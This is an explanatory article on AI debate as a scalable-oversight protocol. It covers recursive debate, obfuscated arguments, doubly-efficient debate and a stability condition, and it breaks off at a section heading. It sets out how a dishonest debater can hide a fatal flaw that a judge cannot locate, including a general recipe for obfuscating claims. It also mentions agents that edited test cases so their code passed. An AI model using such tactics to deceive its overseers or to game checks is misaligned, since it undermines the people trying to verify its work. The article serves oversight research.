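# Stability in AI debate: when a debate can stand in for a computation too large to run

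## Background: debate as a shortcut through a computation too large to run

AI debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on work that people cannot fully check. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judges who argued better, and the verdict becomes the training reward for both systems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. It is one of several responses to the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to give a system accurate feedback when its judges lack the skill or time to check its work.

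Debate is meant to stand in for a much larger process, in which people would examine every consideration that bears on an answer, one small question at a time, and combine their findings by fixed rules. That process is too large to carry out. A debate covers only a tiny part of it but is meant to reach the same verdict. Whether it does depends on the structure of the argument and the abilities of the debaters, and much of the theoretical work since 2018 has been an attempt to specify exactly how.

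### A paper too long to check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an example. An AI agent receives a question in the quantitative social sciences, some data sources and a loose description of the project, and returns a finished research paper with its code. Along the way it makes many decisions for which several choices are defensible. It must also meet unstated requirements, such as not computing hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then building the paper around the most surprising one. A reader of the finished paper may be unable to tell whether the agent did this. Finding out could take an expert weeks with the code and the literature, and training needs a verdict on a great many such papers.

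Shortening the check is risky because training rewards any output that passes it. Li and colleagues point to software agents that learned to edit the test cases so that their code always passed.

The paper is easier to judge in pieces. Suppose it relies on a modelling assumption, and everyone agrees to accept that assumption if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. The question of whether to accept the assumption then becomes 99 narrower questions, one about each paper. Each of these is still hard to judge, so it splits into questions about the study's design, data and analysis. Those split further, until the remaining questions are ones a person can settle in a few minutes, such as whether a table agrees with the text beside it.

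### The ideal computation

The theory of debate starts from a human-judgement oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns the human answer as a 0 or a 1. A program can query the oracle in a single step but has no access to its internal workings, just as nobody can inspect the procedure by which a person reaches a judgement. The program may be a plan in ordinary language. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a literature review on caffeine and learning: find the studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws, and run the statistics on the rest. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" requires judgement, so that step needs calls to the oracle.

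Li and colleagues arrange such a computation as a decomposition tree. The original claim is at the top and splits into q subclaims, where q is the width of the tree. Each subclaim splits into q more, and after d levels (the depth) every branch ends in a leaf, a claim that a single question to the oracle settles. An aggregator is an agreed rule that takes the answers to a claim's q subclaims and returns the answer to that claim. In the running example, the aggregator at the top is majority vote. The simplest aggregator is AND, under which a claim is true only if all its subclaims are.

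The only requirement for an aggregator is that it returns the correct answer to a claim when given correct answers to the subclaims. It may also reject a proposed split whose validity is hard to verify, and the debater who proposed that split immediately loses. All parties fix the aggregator before the debate begins, but the tree grows as the debaters propose splits, and nobody writes most of it down.

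The ideal computation evaluates the whole tree from the leaves up. People answer the question at every leaf, the aggregator combines each group of q answers into one answer a level higher, and after d such steps a single answer to the original claim remains. Each level of splitting multiplies the number of leaves by q, so a full run needs q^d human answers. With q = 99 and d = 3, that is 970,299 answers. At five minutes each, one person would need about forty years of full-time work to check one assumption in one paper, and a fourth level would multiply that time by 99.

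*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, and gives a reason to define an ideal computation, M, that nobody will run. Nobody can compare the system's answers directly with the truth, which is why scalable oversight is needed, but a proof can connect them to M. The argument therefore has two parts. The first is that the trained system gives the same answers as a slightly perturbed version of M. The second, that slightly perturbed versions of M mostly give true answers, is a hypothesis, and systematic errors in the human answers could make it false however good the debate protocol is.

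### Amplification and HCH

Trees of this kind were proposed before AI debate. In 2016 Paul Christiano described a person, Hugh, who can question a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the same machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who consults further copies, and so on. Christiano named the process HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", and proposed it as a precise stand-in for a person's enlightened judgement. If each copy may ask q questions and the consultation stops after d levels, HCH is the same as the ideal computation, with a human as the aggregator.

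Iterated amplification is an attempt to train a model towards that ideal. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a loop. A human breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, the human combines the answers, and the model is trained to predict the combined answer directly. At first the model answers at random, so the human can answer only easy questions, without its help. Once the model has learned those, the human can use its answers to tackle slightly harder ones. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an "exponentially large team of copies" of the human would do. The paper's experiments used five toy algorithmic tasks, with a hand-coded rule instead of a person breaking up the questions, so they don't show whether people can break up real questions well enough.

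Irving and colleagues write that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better. The two differ mainly in who handles the subquestions. In amplification, a human (or a model of one) asks them, and an independent copy of the model answers each. In debate, the debaters do both, and a debater who answers a subquestion has a position to defend. This difference matters when a question has many branches. A debate needs only two moves to find the best of a thousand holiday destinations, with Alice naming a place and Bob winning if he names a better one. Amplification needs a tree of subquestions whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of places, unless the part of the system that asks the questions is also trained as an adversary.

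### One path instead of all of them

In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving described both amplification and debate as "methods for accelerated evaluation of large computations". Taking every branch of such a computation would require exponential work, but in a debate the debaters choose which branch to take.

In the debate game proposed in 2018, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, then a judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They don't discuss the beaches, the climate or the merits of Hawaii. A debater who switches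 to a new line of argument concedes the old one and loses.

Such an exchange follows one path through the tree of all possible arguments. Because strong opponents chose that path, it also carries information about the paths they didn't take. If Alice had a better objection to Bali, she would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. The best first move depends on the whole tree of possible games, but an amateur who watches two professionals play one game learns something about which of them is stronger.

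### The recursive protocol

Free-form argument is hard to prove theorems about and hard to judge. In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran debates between people on physics puzzles, described in *Writeup*, and found that the dishonest side could often dodge questions and steer attention away from the weak parts of its case. To address this, they introduced explicit recursion, in which each new round deals with one claim from the round before and the judge decides the whole debate on the last and narrowest claim.

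Irving and colleagues had already given a mathematical version of this recursion, in an example about counting the primes below 2^n. A judge can quickly test one number for primality but cannot test all 2^n. So Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. The two half counts add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them must be wrong too. Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob picks again, and after n rounds the range has shrunk to a single number, which the judge tests. For n = 100, the range holds about 10^30 numbers, but the judge does only simple arithmetic and one primality test.

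On a general decomposition tree, the protocol runs like this:

1. Alice answers the claim at the top.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims and answers each of them. The aggregator, applied to her answers, must return the answer she has already given for the claim; otherwise she loses.
3. Bob picks one subclaim that he says she has answered wrongly.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until the debate reaches a leaf.
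5. The human answers the question at the leaf. Alice wins if her answer matches, and Bob wins if it does not.

For the research paper, Alice would say that the modelling assumption holds and give her answer for each of the 99 published papers. Bob might dispute one that she counts as sound support. She would defend that claim by splitting it into smaller ones, and two rounds later a person would compare a table with a paragraph. The debate would use one human answer instead of the 970,299 that the ideal computation needs.

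### What debate can decide when the debaters have no limits

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to measure which problems debate can decide. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, H can decide the problems in the class P. With a single adviser who supplies evidence, H can decide those in NP, where a "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check. With two opposed advisers, Alice and Bob, who make one statement each, H can decide problems at the next level up, where the answer is "yes" if Alice has a statement that satisfies H no matter what Bob replies.

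Every further turn adds another "there is a statement by Alice" or "for every reply by Bob". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems that debate can decide are those in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The 2018 theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play, in a debate of polynomial length, produces the right answer. The proof takes two lines, because these alternating statements are a standard way to characterise PSPACE. It doesn't depend on how H works internally, so it also holds when H consults a human-judgement oracle.

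PSPACE contains the prime-counting problem, the simulation of a deterministic process for exponentially many steps (provided its state stays small), and recursion over an exponentially large tree of polynomial depth. The ideal computation is a recursion of this last kind. With perfect debaters, a debate therefore needs to follow only one path through the tree, and the tree's depth is the only feature of its shape that matters.

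Irving and colleagues assumed perfect debaters with unlimited computing power, so that the judge was the only bottleneck. They called the result an analogy and did not expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE.

### Completeness, soundness and debaters with limits

A debate protocol needs two guarantees. Completeness means that a debater who argues for a true answer can win. Soundness means that an opponent can beat a debater who argues for a false answer. The recursive protocol has both when the debaters have unlimited computing power.

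If Alice's answer at the top is right, she works out the correct answer to every subclaim, and the aggregator returns the same top answer as hers. Wherever Bob leads the debate, it ends at a leaf that she has answered correctly. If her top answer is wrong, at least one of her answers to the subclaims must also be wrong, because the aggregator would return the correct answer if they were all right. Bob works out where she is wrong and picks that subclaim. The same reasoning applies at each level below, so he can follow the error to a leaf, where the human contradicts her.

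In both halves of that argument, "works out" stands for a great deal of computation. In the prime-counting game, the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for producing one count takes on the order of 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10^15 for n = 100. More generally, the honest debater may have to simulate exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) aims to remove the assumption that it can do so.

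Real debaters can carry out only a feasible number of computational steps, and they are often about equally strong, since both may be copies of one model. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore aim for an honest debater to be able to win with computation comparable to the opponent's.

Under such limits, an honest Alice can still win if she can find subclaims that she is able to answer. Bob has a harder task because Alice chooses the subclaims and, as Li and colleagues point out, finding the false one may take far more computation than producing the list did. A dishonest Alice can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can locate, so that Bob can only guess. If exactly one of her q answers is wrong at each level, a random pick follows the error with probability 1/q each time and reaches the faulty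 leaf with probability 1/q^d, or one in 970,299 in the running example. To catch the error with any confidence, the two would have to repeat the debate about as many times as the tree has leaves, which would cancel the computation saved by debating.

Bob's task is easier when a claim fails only if many of its subclaims are false, because even a blind guess then has a fair chance of landing on a false one. Later protocols build on this through a condition called stability, which limits how much small errors in the subclaims can change the claim above them. The 2018 theorem did not need this condition because its debaters could find every flaw. For debaters who cannot, the question is what must be true of the tree for one path to reveal the value of the whole.

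## Obfuscated arguments: how an honest debater loses to a flaw nobody can find

Theorists saw early on that good play in the recursive protocol might take too much computation. Debates between people later suggested that a liar could exploit this on ordinary questions, without any special mathematical trick. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, and that they had no fix.

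### Debates between people about physics

The experiments began at OpenAI in 2019, with people in place of AI systems. One debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The debaters were researchers and contractors who knew more physics than the judges. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. One question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

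At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers from Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, were to judge the transcripts. Barnes and colleagues planned to compare the judges' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy after reading a single explanation. They dropped this plan, partly because the debates were unreliable even with very able judges who spent about an hour on them. They then set a stricter target, which was for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time in at most ten minutes. In later rounds, judges had to pass a short critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would be hard for them.

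The dishonest side kept finding ways to win or stall, and the team kept changing the rules in response.

| Dishonest tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and changing the subject | Each round deals with one disputed claim from the round before |
| Making true claims that together suggest a false conclusion | Debaters may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Using a word in different senses in different branches | Cross-examination of an earlier copy of the debater |
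| Returning to the same question again and again | A debater pays part of their score to choose the next branch |
| Overstating a probability to look more accurate | A scoring rule that makes overconfidence costly on average |

The iceberg debates led to the cross-examination rule. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from a melting iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one step and the ice with its air bubble in another. Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater as it was when it made the original statement. The copy doesn't know which step is now under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. People can't be copied, so in human debates a teammate who has read only the earlier part of the debate answers instead.

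Barnes told Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP that an honest debater can pay for several choices in a row under the payment rule, because they lead to a clear mistake and winning returns the money. A dishonest debater who pays to attack a sound argument never gets the money back. The rule therefore depends on the honest debater knowing where the mistake is, and the dishonest side's next tactic removed that advantage.

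### The two water pipes

In one early case, Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. For the honest side, she had a general argument that both pipes must squirt equally far if friction and other energy losses are ignored, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. A correct argument for a difference would therefore have to involve such losses.

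The dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle:

1. Where a fluid flows faster, at the same height, its pressure is lower.
2. This holds when the fluid loses no energy.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt farther.
4. Applied to these pipes, the principle suggests that the pressure is higher in one than in the other.
5. Water from that pipe therefore squirts farther.

The argument concludes that there is a difference without relying on friction, so Barnes was fairly sure it was wrong. But she couldn't point to the faulty step, and the recursive protocol requires the honest debater to pick one. Barnes was playing both sides, so the dishonest debater didn't know where the flaw was either.

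A judge might still prefer the perpetual-motion argument because it is simpler. Barnes and colleagues did not want to depend on that, since the judge would have to weigh two whole arguments in an unfamiliar field, which debate is meant to avoid.

Barnes and Christiano then built full argument trees of this kind for the iceberg problem, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They found no easy way to locate the flaw without checking every node, and at the early branches they could not tell which half of the tree contained it. As far as they could tell, someone could build such a tree for every physics question they had studied.

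This evidence is suggestive but limited. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" the effect. They had written a number of these arguments and found them convincing on review, but had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They gave no figure for how many debates were lost this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues go further, citing the experiments as a sign that obfuscation is a "likely attractor state in some settings". The examples show that people can write such arguments, but not how readily a trained model would learn to write them.

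### A number that Bob cannot factor

In physics it is hard to say exactly what a debater knows. Barnes and Christiano also gave an example from number theory where this is clear, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues later expressed that example as a decomposition tree.

Let x be the product of two different large primes, such as RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The question is whether x is prime, and Alice falsely answers that it is.

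Bob can quickly show that she is wrong. If an odd number x is prime, dividing 2^(x−1) by x leaves a remainder of 1. For x = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime. The calculation does not help find the factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test repeats a refined version of this check with random numbers in place of 2. Each repetition exposes a composite number with probability at least 3/4, so twenty repetitions miss a composite number less than once in a trillion times. A computer can run all twenty on a 617-digit number in well under a second.

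Alice supports her answer with a search that she has not carried out. One of the two primes is smaller than the square root of x, and it is the only factor of x between 2 and that square root. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice divides the range from 2 to the square root of x into q intervals, and claims for each one that it contains no factor of x. If all q claims were true, x would be prime, so the aggregator (AND) returns her answer.
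2. Bob picks an interval that he says contains a factor.
3. Alice divides that interval into q smaller ones and makes the same claim about each.
4. They repeat this until the interval is a single number. The judge divides x by it and sees whether there is a remainder.

Exactly one of Alice's q claims at the first level is false. Bob knows this because the primality test shows that x is composite. To find the false claim, he would need to know roughly how large the smaller prime factor is, and he can't learn that from the test. If he picks a wrong interval, all of Alice's later claims are true, and she wins at the leaf because her answer there is correct.

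If Bob could reliably choose the right interval, he could factor x. For RSA-2048, the range holds about 10^308 numbers, so with ten intervals at each level, Bob would reach the prime after about 308 correct choices in a row. A debate of 308 rounds is short enough to run, but if Bob guesses every time, his chance of reaching the prime is about 1 in 10^308.

The example therefore depends on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved. The computer scientist Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, calls the question one of the most perplexing puzzles in complexity theory. As of early December 2026, no fast method is public, and the recent record falls far short of one. In September, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing software and factored RSA-896, a challenge number of 896 binary digits. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, this used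 about 30 years of graphics-processor time over ten days.

Confidence that factoring is hard has nevertheless fallen. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing the two companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not identify the systems or the methods. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers from the US government's guidance that the weaknesses probably affect a family of schemes based on elliptic curves, and that RSA, which relies on factoring, "might" be fine for now. But Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who received a briefing, tells people to assume that RSA is affected too, in a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

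If a fast factoring method appears, Bob will be able to win this debate, but Alice could still try the same tactic on other questions. In the general form that Barnes and colleagues describe, the question is whether any string of bits satisfies some condition. Bob has a sound argument that such a string must exist, but neither debater can find one. Alice denies that any such string exists, divides the possibilities into cases and lets Bob guess which case contains one.

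### What random search costs

When a tree of width q and depth d has a single flawed leaf and Bob can only guess, his chance of reaching it is q^−d. With a width of 10 and a depth of 6, that is one in a million. Alice wins whenever he misses it, and training would then reward her for lying.

Bob would need about three million debates for a 95% chance of reaching the flaw. That is three times the number of leaves in the tree, because random paths often end at leaves that earlier debates already reached.

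Bob's chance of finding a flaw in a random debate is proportional to the number of flaws. If a tenth of the leaves are false, 22 random debates give him a 90% chance of reaching one, so a liar will try to keep the number small. Barnes and colleagues show how Alice might do this in a counting problem like the prime-counting game. Suppose that both debaters can count exactly in short ranges but only estimate in longer ones, and that Alice overstates the total by 1,000. She estimates the count for each half and divides the excess evenly, so each half is too high by about 500 and each quarter by about 250. After ten splits the typical error is about one, and if her estimates are good, further splits leave most ranges with no error. If it takes thirty splits to reach ranges that the debaters can count, there will be about a billion ranges with roughly a thousand errors among them, so Bob's chance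 of ending at an error is again about one in a million.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw when the argument is wrong. This is true if the argument is small, or robust enough to stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong. Brown-Cohen and Irving credit Barnes and Christiano's post with identifying the need for stability, though the post does not use that word. Barnes and Christiano also believed that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither small nor robust, but their experiments could not settle whether this is true.

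### Why the judge cannot reject every such argument

The judge could rule against any large argument that nobody can check properly. This would defeat Alice's false claim about x, but also honest debaters whose arguments need many steps.

Suppose Bob has to prove that RSA-2048 is composite. He says that a lemma is true, and that it implies his test is always right when it reports a composite number. Alice can reply that one of these steps is wrong but that she doesn't know which. Bob made the same complaint about her intervals. In both cases the judge sees one debater confident in a long argument and the other insisting that it has a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, but if a dishonest argument has one flaw among a million leaves, a judge who checks 100 of them will also find them all correct 99.99% of the time.

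Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular example would defeat debate. Bob could probably persuade the judge that an error in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number. Alice's failure to find an error would then count in favour of his proof, while his failure to find a factor would count for very little. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes later attributed the difference to the debaters' mathematical concepts, which let them quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is correct.

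For the physics arguments, she and Christiano looked for a similar difference and did not find one. They considered two possible signs of obfuscation. The first was a mismatch between the argument and how the debater came to believe the answer, but honest experts often reach an answer through intuition and shortcuts, then have to construct a different argument that a layperson can follow. The second was that the argument is long and depends on every step, which can also be true of honest arguments. One honest physics tree already had about 30 nodes with less than half the argument expanded. The two sides' probabilities for its leaves were never further apart than about 100% and 96%, so a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of an answer to favour the honest side.

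A reader of the post suggested a further debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert may be unable to defend their grounds for suspicion in a debate. For example, a physicist who has worked on many similar problems may feel that an approach will get messy, but have no chain of small, checkable steps to support that feeling. According to the same discussion, iterated amplification has a similar weakness. A decomposition may include questions the model can't answer, and people can't always tell it from a good decomposition without unpacking the whole tree.

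Barnes has described obfuscation as a problem of completeness. A protocol can be sound if it ignores every argument that might be obfuscated, but honest debaters then lose whenever their only arguments are long and fragile. Debaters can instead write out the whole argument, as in doubly-efficient debate, but this limits them to arguments short enough to write. For debaters who run in polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano put the limit at the class MA, the problems whose answers a randomised judge can check from a written proof of polynomial length. The original hope was to reach PSPACE. Prover-estimator debate lets Bob express his doubt as probabilities, so he doesn't have to name the false step.

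### A recipe for obfuscating any claim

Barnes and Christiano also sketched a general method for producing these arguments, which would make the problem much more serious if it worked for every claim. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim related to the answer she has to defend. The subclaim should be likely to be true if her answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. It must also sound like something an honest debater would say, and support her answer substantially if the judge accepts it. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer. When her opponent attacks either part, she defends it in the same way.

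They worked through a version in formal logic. P ⇒ Q means "P implies Q", which is false only if P is true and Q is false. Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a proposition A that neither debater can settle, and claims both A and A ⇒ F. One of these claims must be false, but which one depends on whether A is true.

To defend A, she picks another undecided proposition, B, and claims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To defend A ⇒ F, she picks C, and claims C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). Exactly one of these four claims is false:

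| If | the false claim is |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false and B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true and C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true and C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If A, B and C are independent and each as likely to be true as false, the flaw is equally likely to be in any of the four places. After twenty levels, the tree has more than a million leaves, only one of them false. Alice needs one new undecided proposition for each claim that Bob makes her defend, or about twenty in the whole debate. She doesn't have to write out the tree or know where the flaw is.

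The method requires Bob to know almost nothing at every split, a condition that may be hard to meet. If he could pick the correct half 90% of the time, he would follow the error through all twenty levels in about 12% of debates. If he guessed at random, he would do so in about one debate in a million. A physicist knows many things related to real propositions about icebergs or trains, so these propositions may not behave like independent coin flips.

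In her 2025 comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that the sketch may well fail for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. She also suggested that the honest debaters in the original experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. If so, a better honest debater could have won some of the debates that seemed to show a limit of the method, without any change to the rules.

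## Doubly-efficient debate: writing the whole computation down

In the debate about RSA-2048, Alice never carries out the search she claims to have done. Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, prevents this by requiring her to write out every step of the computation. The name comes from a branch of complexity theory in which both the party proving a claim and the party checking it must work quickly.

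### One transcript, one disputed step

The debate concerns a procedure M and a question x, both fixed in advance. M may be a plan in ordinary language, such as the caffeine review, with some steps that require human judgement. Running M on x takes T steps. Alice claims the result is 1 ("yes"), and Bob claims it is 0.

1. Alice writes a transcript with the result of every step. Where M calls for human judgement, she writes the answer that she predicts a person would give.
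2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and to the earlier entries that it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks whether the step follows from them. If the step is a human judgement, a person answers that one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

If the true result is 1, Alice runs M and copies down what happens, so Bob has no error to point to. If the true result is 0, her transcript must differ from the true run somewhere to end in 1. Bob runs M himself, compares the two and points to the first entry that differs. All the earlier entries are correct, so this one can't follow from them, and the judge will see the mistake. Bob has to pick the first difference because later entries may follow correctly from Alice's error.

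Obfuscation fails here because Bob can find an error by running the computation himself. If Alice hides a single error among a million steps, he runs the same million steps, which is no more work than an honest Alice would do. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, and in this sense Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe lying as harder than refuting a lie.

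In the RSA-2048 example, M could be a search through all possible factors, but Alice couldn't write the transcript, which would have about 10^308 entries. M could instead be a primality test with its random numbers fixed in advance. That transcript is short enough to write, but Bob can run the same test and see where hers differs.

### What the debaters and the judge must do

The main theorems give the running time of an honest debater, the running time of the judge and the number of human answers needed. In the table, S is the memory that M needs, l is the length of a question to the human, and K measures how sensitive M is to errors in the human answers. The entries leave out constant factors.

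| Version | Honest debater | Judge | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, with fixed human answers | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Full transcript, with fixed human answers | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Full transcript, with noisy human answers | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The halving version works like the prime-counting game, except that instead of a count, Alice states what the computer's memory would contain halfway through the run. Debating a run of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. Although this debate is recursive, Bob can always choose correctly because he can run the whole computation.

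The full-transcript version is a form of cross-examination, since the judge may read selected parts of what the debaters wrote and skip the rest. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little the judge needs to read. For a computation expressed as a network of a million simple logic gates, the judge reads 23 bits. Twenty give the position of the gate Bob disputes, and the other three are the values Alice wrote for its output and two inputs. Their analysis assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and they leave open whether such short checks are enough when that power is limited.

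The method needs human answers only during training, and only to the judge's questions. The debaters predict what people would say, using what they learned before and during training. After training, the two models still debate each new question, but nobody consults a human. Users accept Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

M doesn't have to contain the whole plan. A researcher could ask whether caffeine improves learning and leave Alice to propose a method and justify it. M then consists of two instructions: check that each part of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, then carry out the plan. The theorems still apply and require about the same resources. This extends the protocol to any problem whose solution people could check, given enough time, by reading an argument of polynomial length.

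### The price of a full transcript

Doubly-efficient debate saves human effort, but the debaters have to work through the whole computation. In the running example, the ideal computation has 970,299 leaf questions. Alice must predict the human answer to each one, and Bob must check her predictions. Under the recursive protocol, Alice answers 99 subclaims at each of three levels, or 297 in all. A fourth level would add 99 answers to the recursive debate and raise the number of leaf questions to about 96 million.

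In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this "a significant sacrifice". Their example is a model that submits a large code change. In a recursive debate, the model defends only the parts its opponent attacks. Under the 2023 protocol, it would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

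The protocol also gives up the exponentially long computations that the 2018 result covered, and it works only if people could judge each step.

### When people give different answers

So far, each question has had a single human answer. But people often disagree about whether, say, a study has a clear methodological flaw. In the noisy version of the protocol, querying the oracle is like asking a randomly chosen person, so each question has some probability of a "yes". Running M twice may then give two different transcripts, and Bob can no longer find an error just by comparing Alice's transcript with his own.

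The debaters therefore build one transcript together:

1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next entry is 1, given the entries so far.
2. Each debater asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. The result is uniformly random as long as one of them is honest.
3. The next entry is 1 if this number is no larger than Alice's probability, and 0 otherwise.
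4. Bob may object to Alice's probability at any step. The judge then puts that one question to many people, and Alice loses if the share who say yes is too far from her figure.
5. If Bob never objects, the last entry decides the debate.

Suppose Alice leaves out a caffeine study and says 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them see the flaw.

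A sample of people gives only an estimate of each probability, so the judge must tolerate small discrepancies. A dishonest Alice can exploit this by shifting every probability in her favour by too little for Bob to prove. In a computation of T steps, shifts of about 1/T each can add up to a large change in the result.

### The Lipschitz condition

To limit this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the result to be insensitive to small errors in the oracle. Let O be the true oracle, and write M^O(x) for the result of running M on x with answers from O. M is K-Lipschitz at O if every other oracle O′ satisfies

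sup over x of |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · sup over z of |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

Here "sup" means the largest value, taken over all inputs x on the left and all questions z on the right. If no human probability is off by more than one percentage point, the probability that M returns 1 changes by less than K percentage points. Every procedure of T steps meets the condition for some K about as large as T, so the condition only helps if K is much smaller than T.

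Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast two statistics about a population. Small errors in people's answers barely affect the mean, but they can ruin the XOR, which is 1 if the number of yes answers is odd and 0 if it is even. The table shows these effects for 99 answers, and includes two majority votes from the running example. It assumes that everyone's true answer is certain and that each probability is off by up to one percentage point in the worst direction. The last column uses the sampling formula from the paper's proof.

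| Rule for combining 99 answers | Worst change in the result | K | Human answers if Bob objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return one answer picked at random (the mean) | 1 point | 1 | 20 million |
| Majority vote, 66 yes and 33 no | almost none | about 2.8 | 155 million |
| Majority vote, 50 yes and 49 no | about 40 points | 50 | 50 billion |
| XOR | 43 points | 99 | 195 billion |

K covers errors of every size, so the 66–33 vote has a K of 2.8 even though one-point errors hardly affect the outcome. If each of the 66 yes answers had a 33% chance of becoming a no, the majority would flip about 92% of the time, and 92 divided by 33 is about 2.8.

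The number of human answers grows with the square of K. To limit the total effect of Alice's small shifts, the judge must ensure that each of her probabilities is within a constant multiple of 1/K of the truth, and halving the error of an estimate takes four times as many answers. In the proof, the judge rejects any probability that differs from the sample estimate by 1/(4d) or more, where d is 150K rounded up, and collects 192d² ln 100 answers to make that test reliable. For K = 1, the tolerance is a sixth of a percentage point and the sample is about 20 million people.

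A "constant" number of human judgements therefore means one that doesn't grow with T, though it can still be very large. The protocol saves human effort only if K² is much smaller than T, since running M directly takes at most T judgements. With the constants in the proof, even a procedure with K = 1 would need more than 20 million steps before the debate took fewer judgements than running it directly. A sharper analysis might reduce the constants, but the debate would still save no effort on a computation like the XOR, where K is about as large as T.

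With these resources, an honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, whatever the opponent does. If the debate were repeated 101 times, an honest debater would win the majority about 98% of the time.

The Lipschitz condition is an early form of the stability requirement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend it much as later papers do, by arguing that human probabilities always contain some estimation error, and that if such errors can overturn a result, computing it exactly has little meaning. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), which studies proofs without an opponent, has a related condition. The Lipschitz constant K describes the whole computation, whereas the later measure, rho, describes a single split of a claim into subclaims. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob can find any step that is clearly wrong, so stability is needed only because human answers are noisy. Later protocols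 need it even when human answers are exact, because Bob can't find the flaw.

### A machine-checked proof

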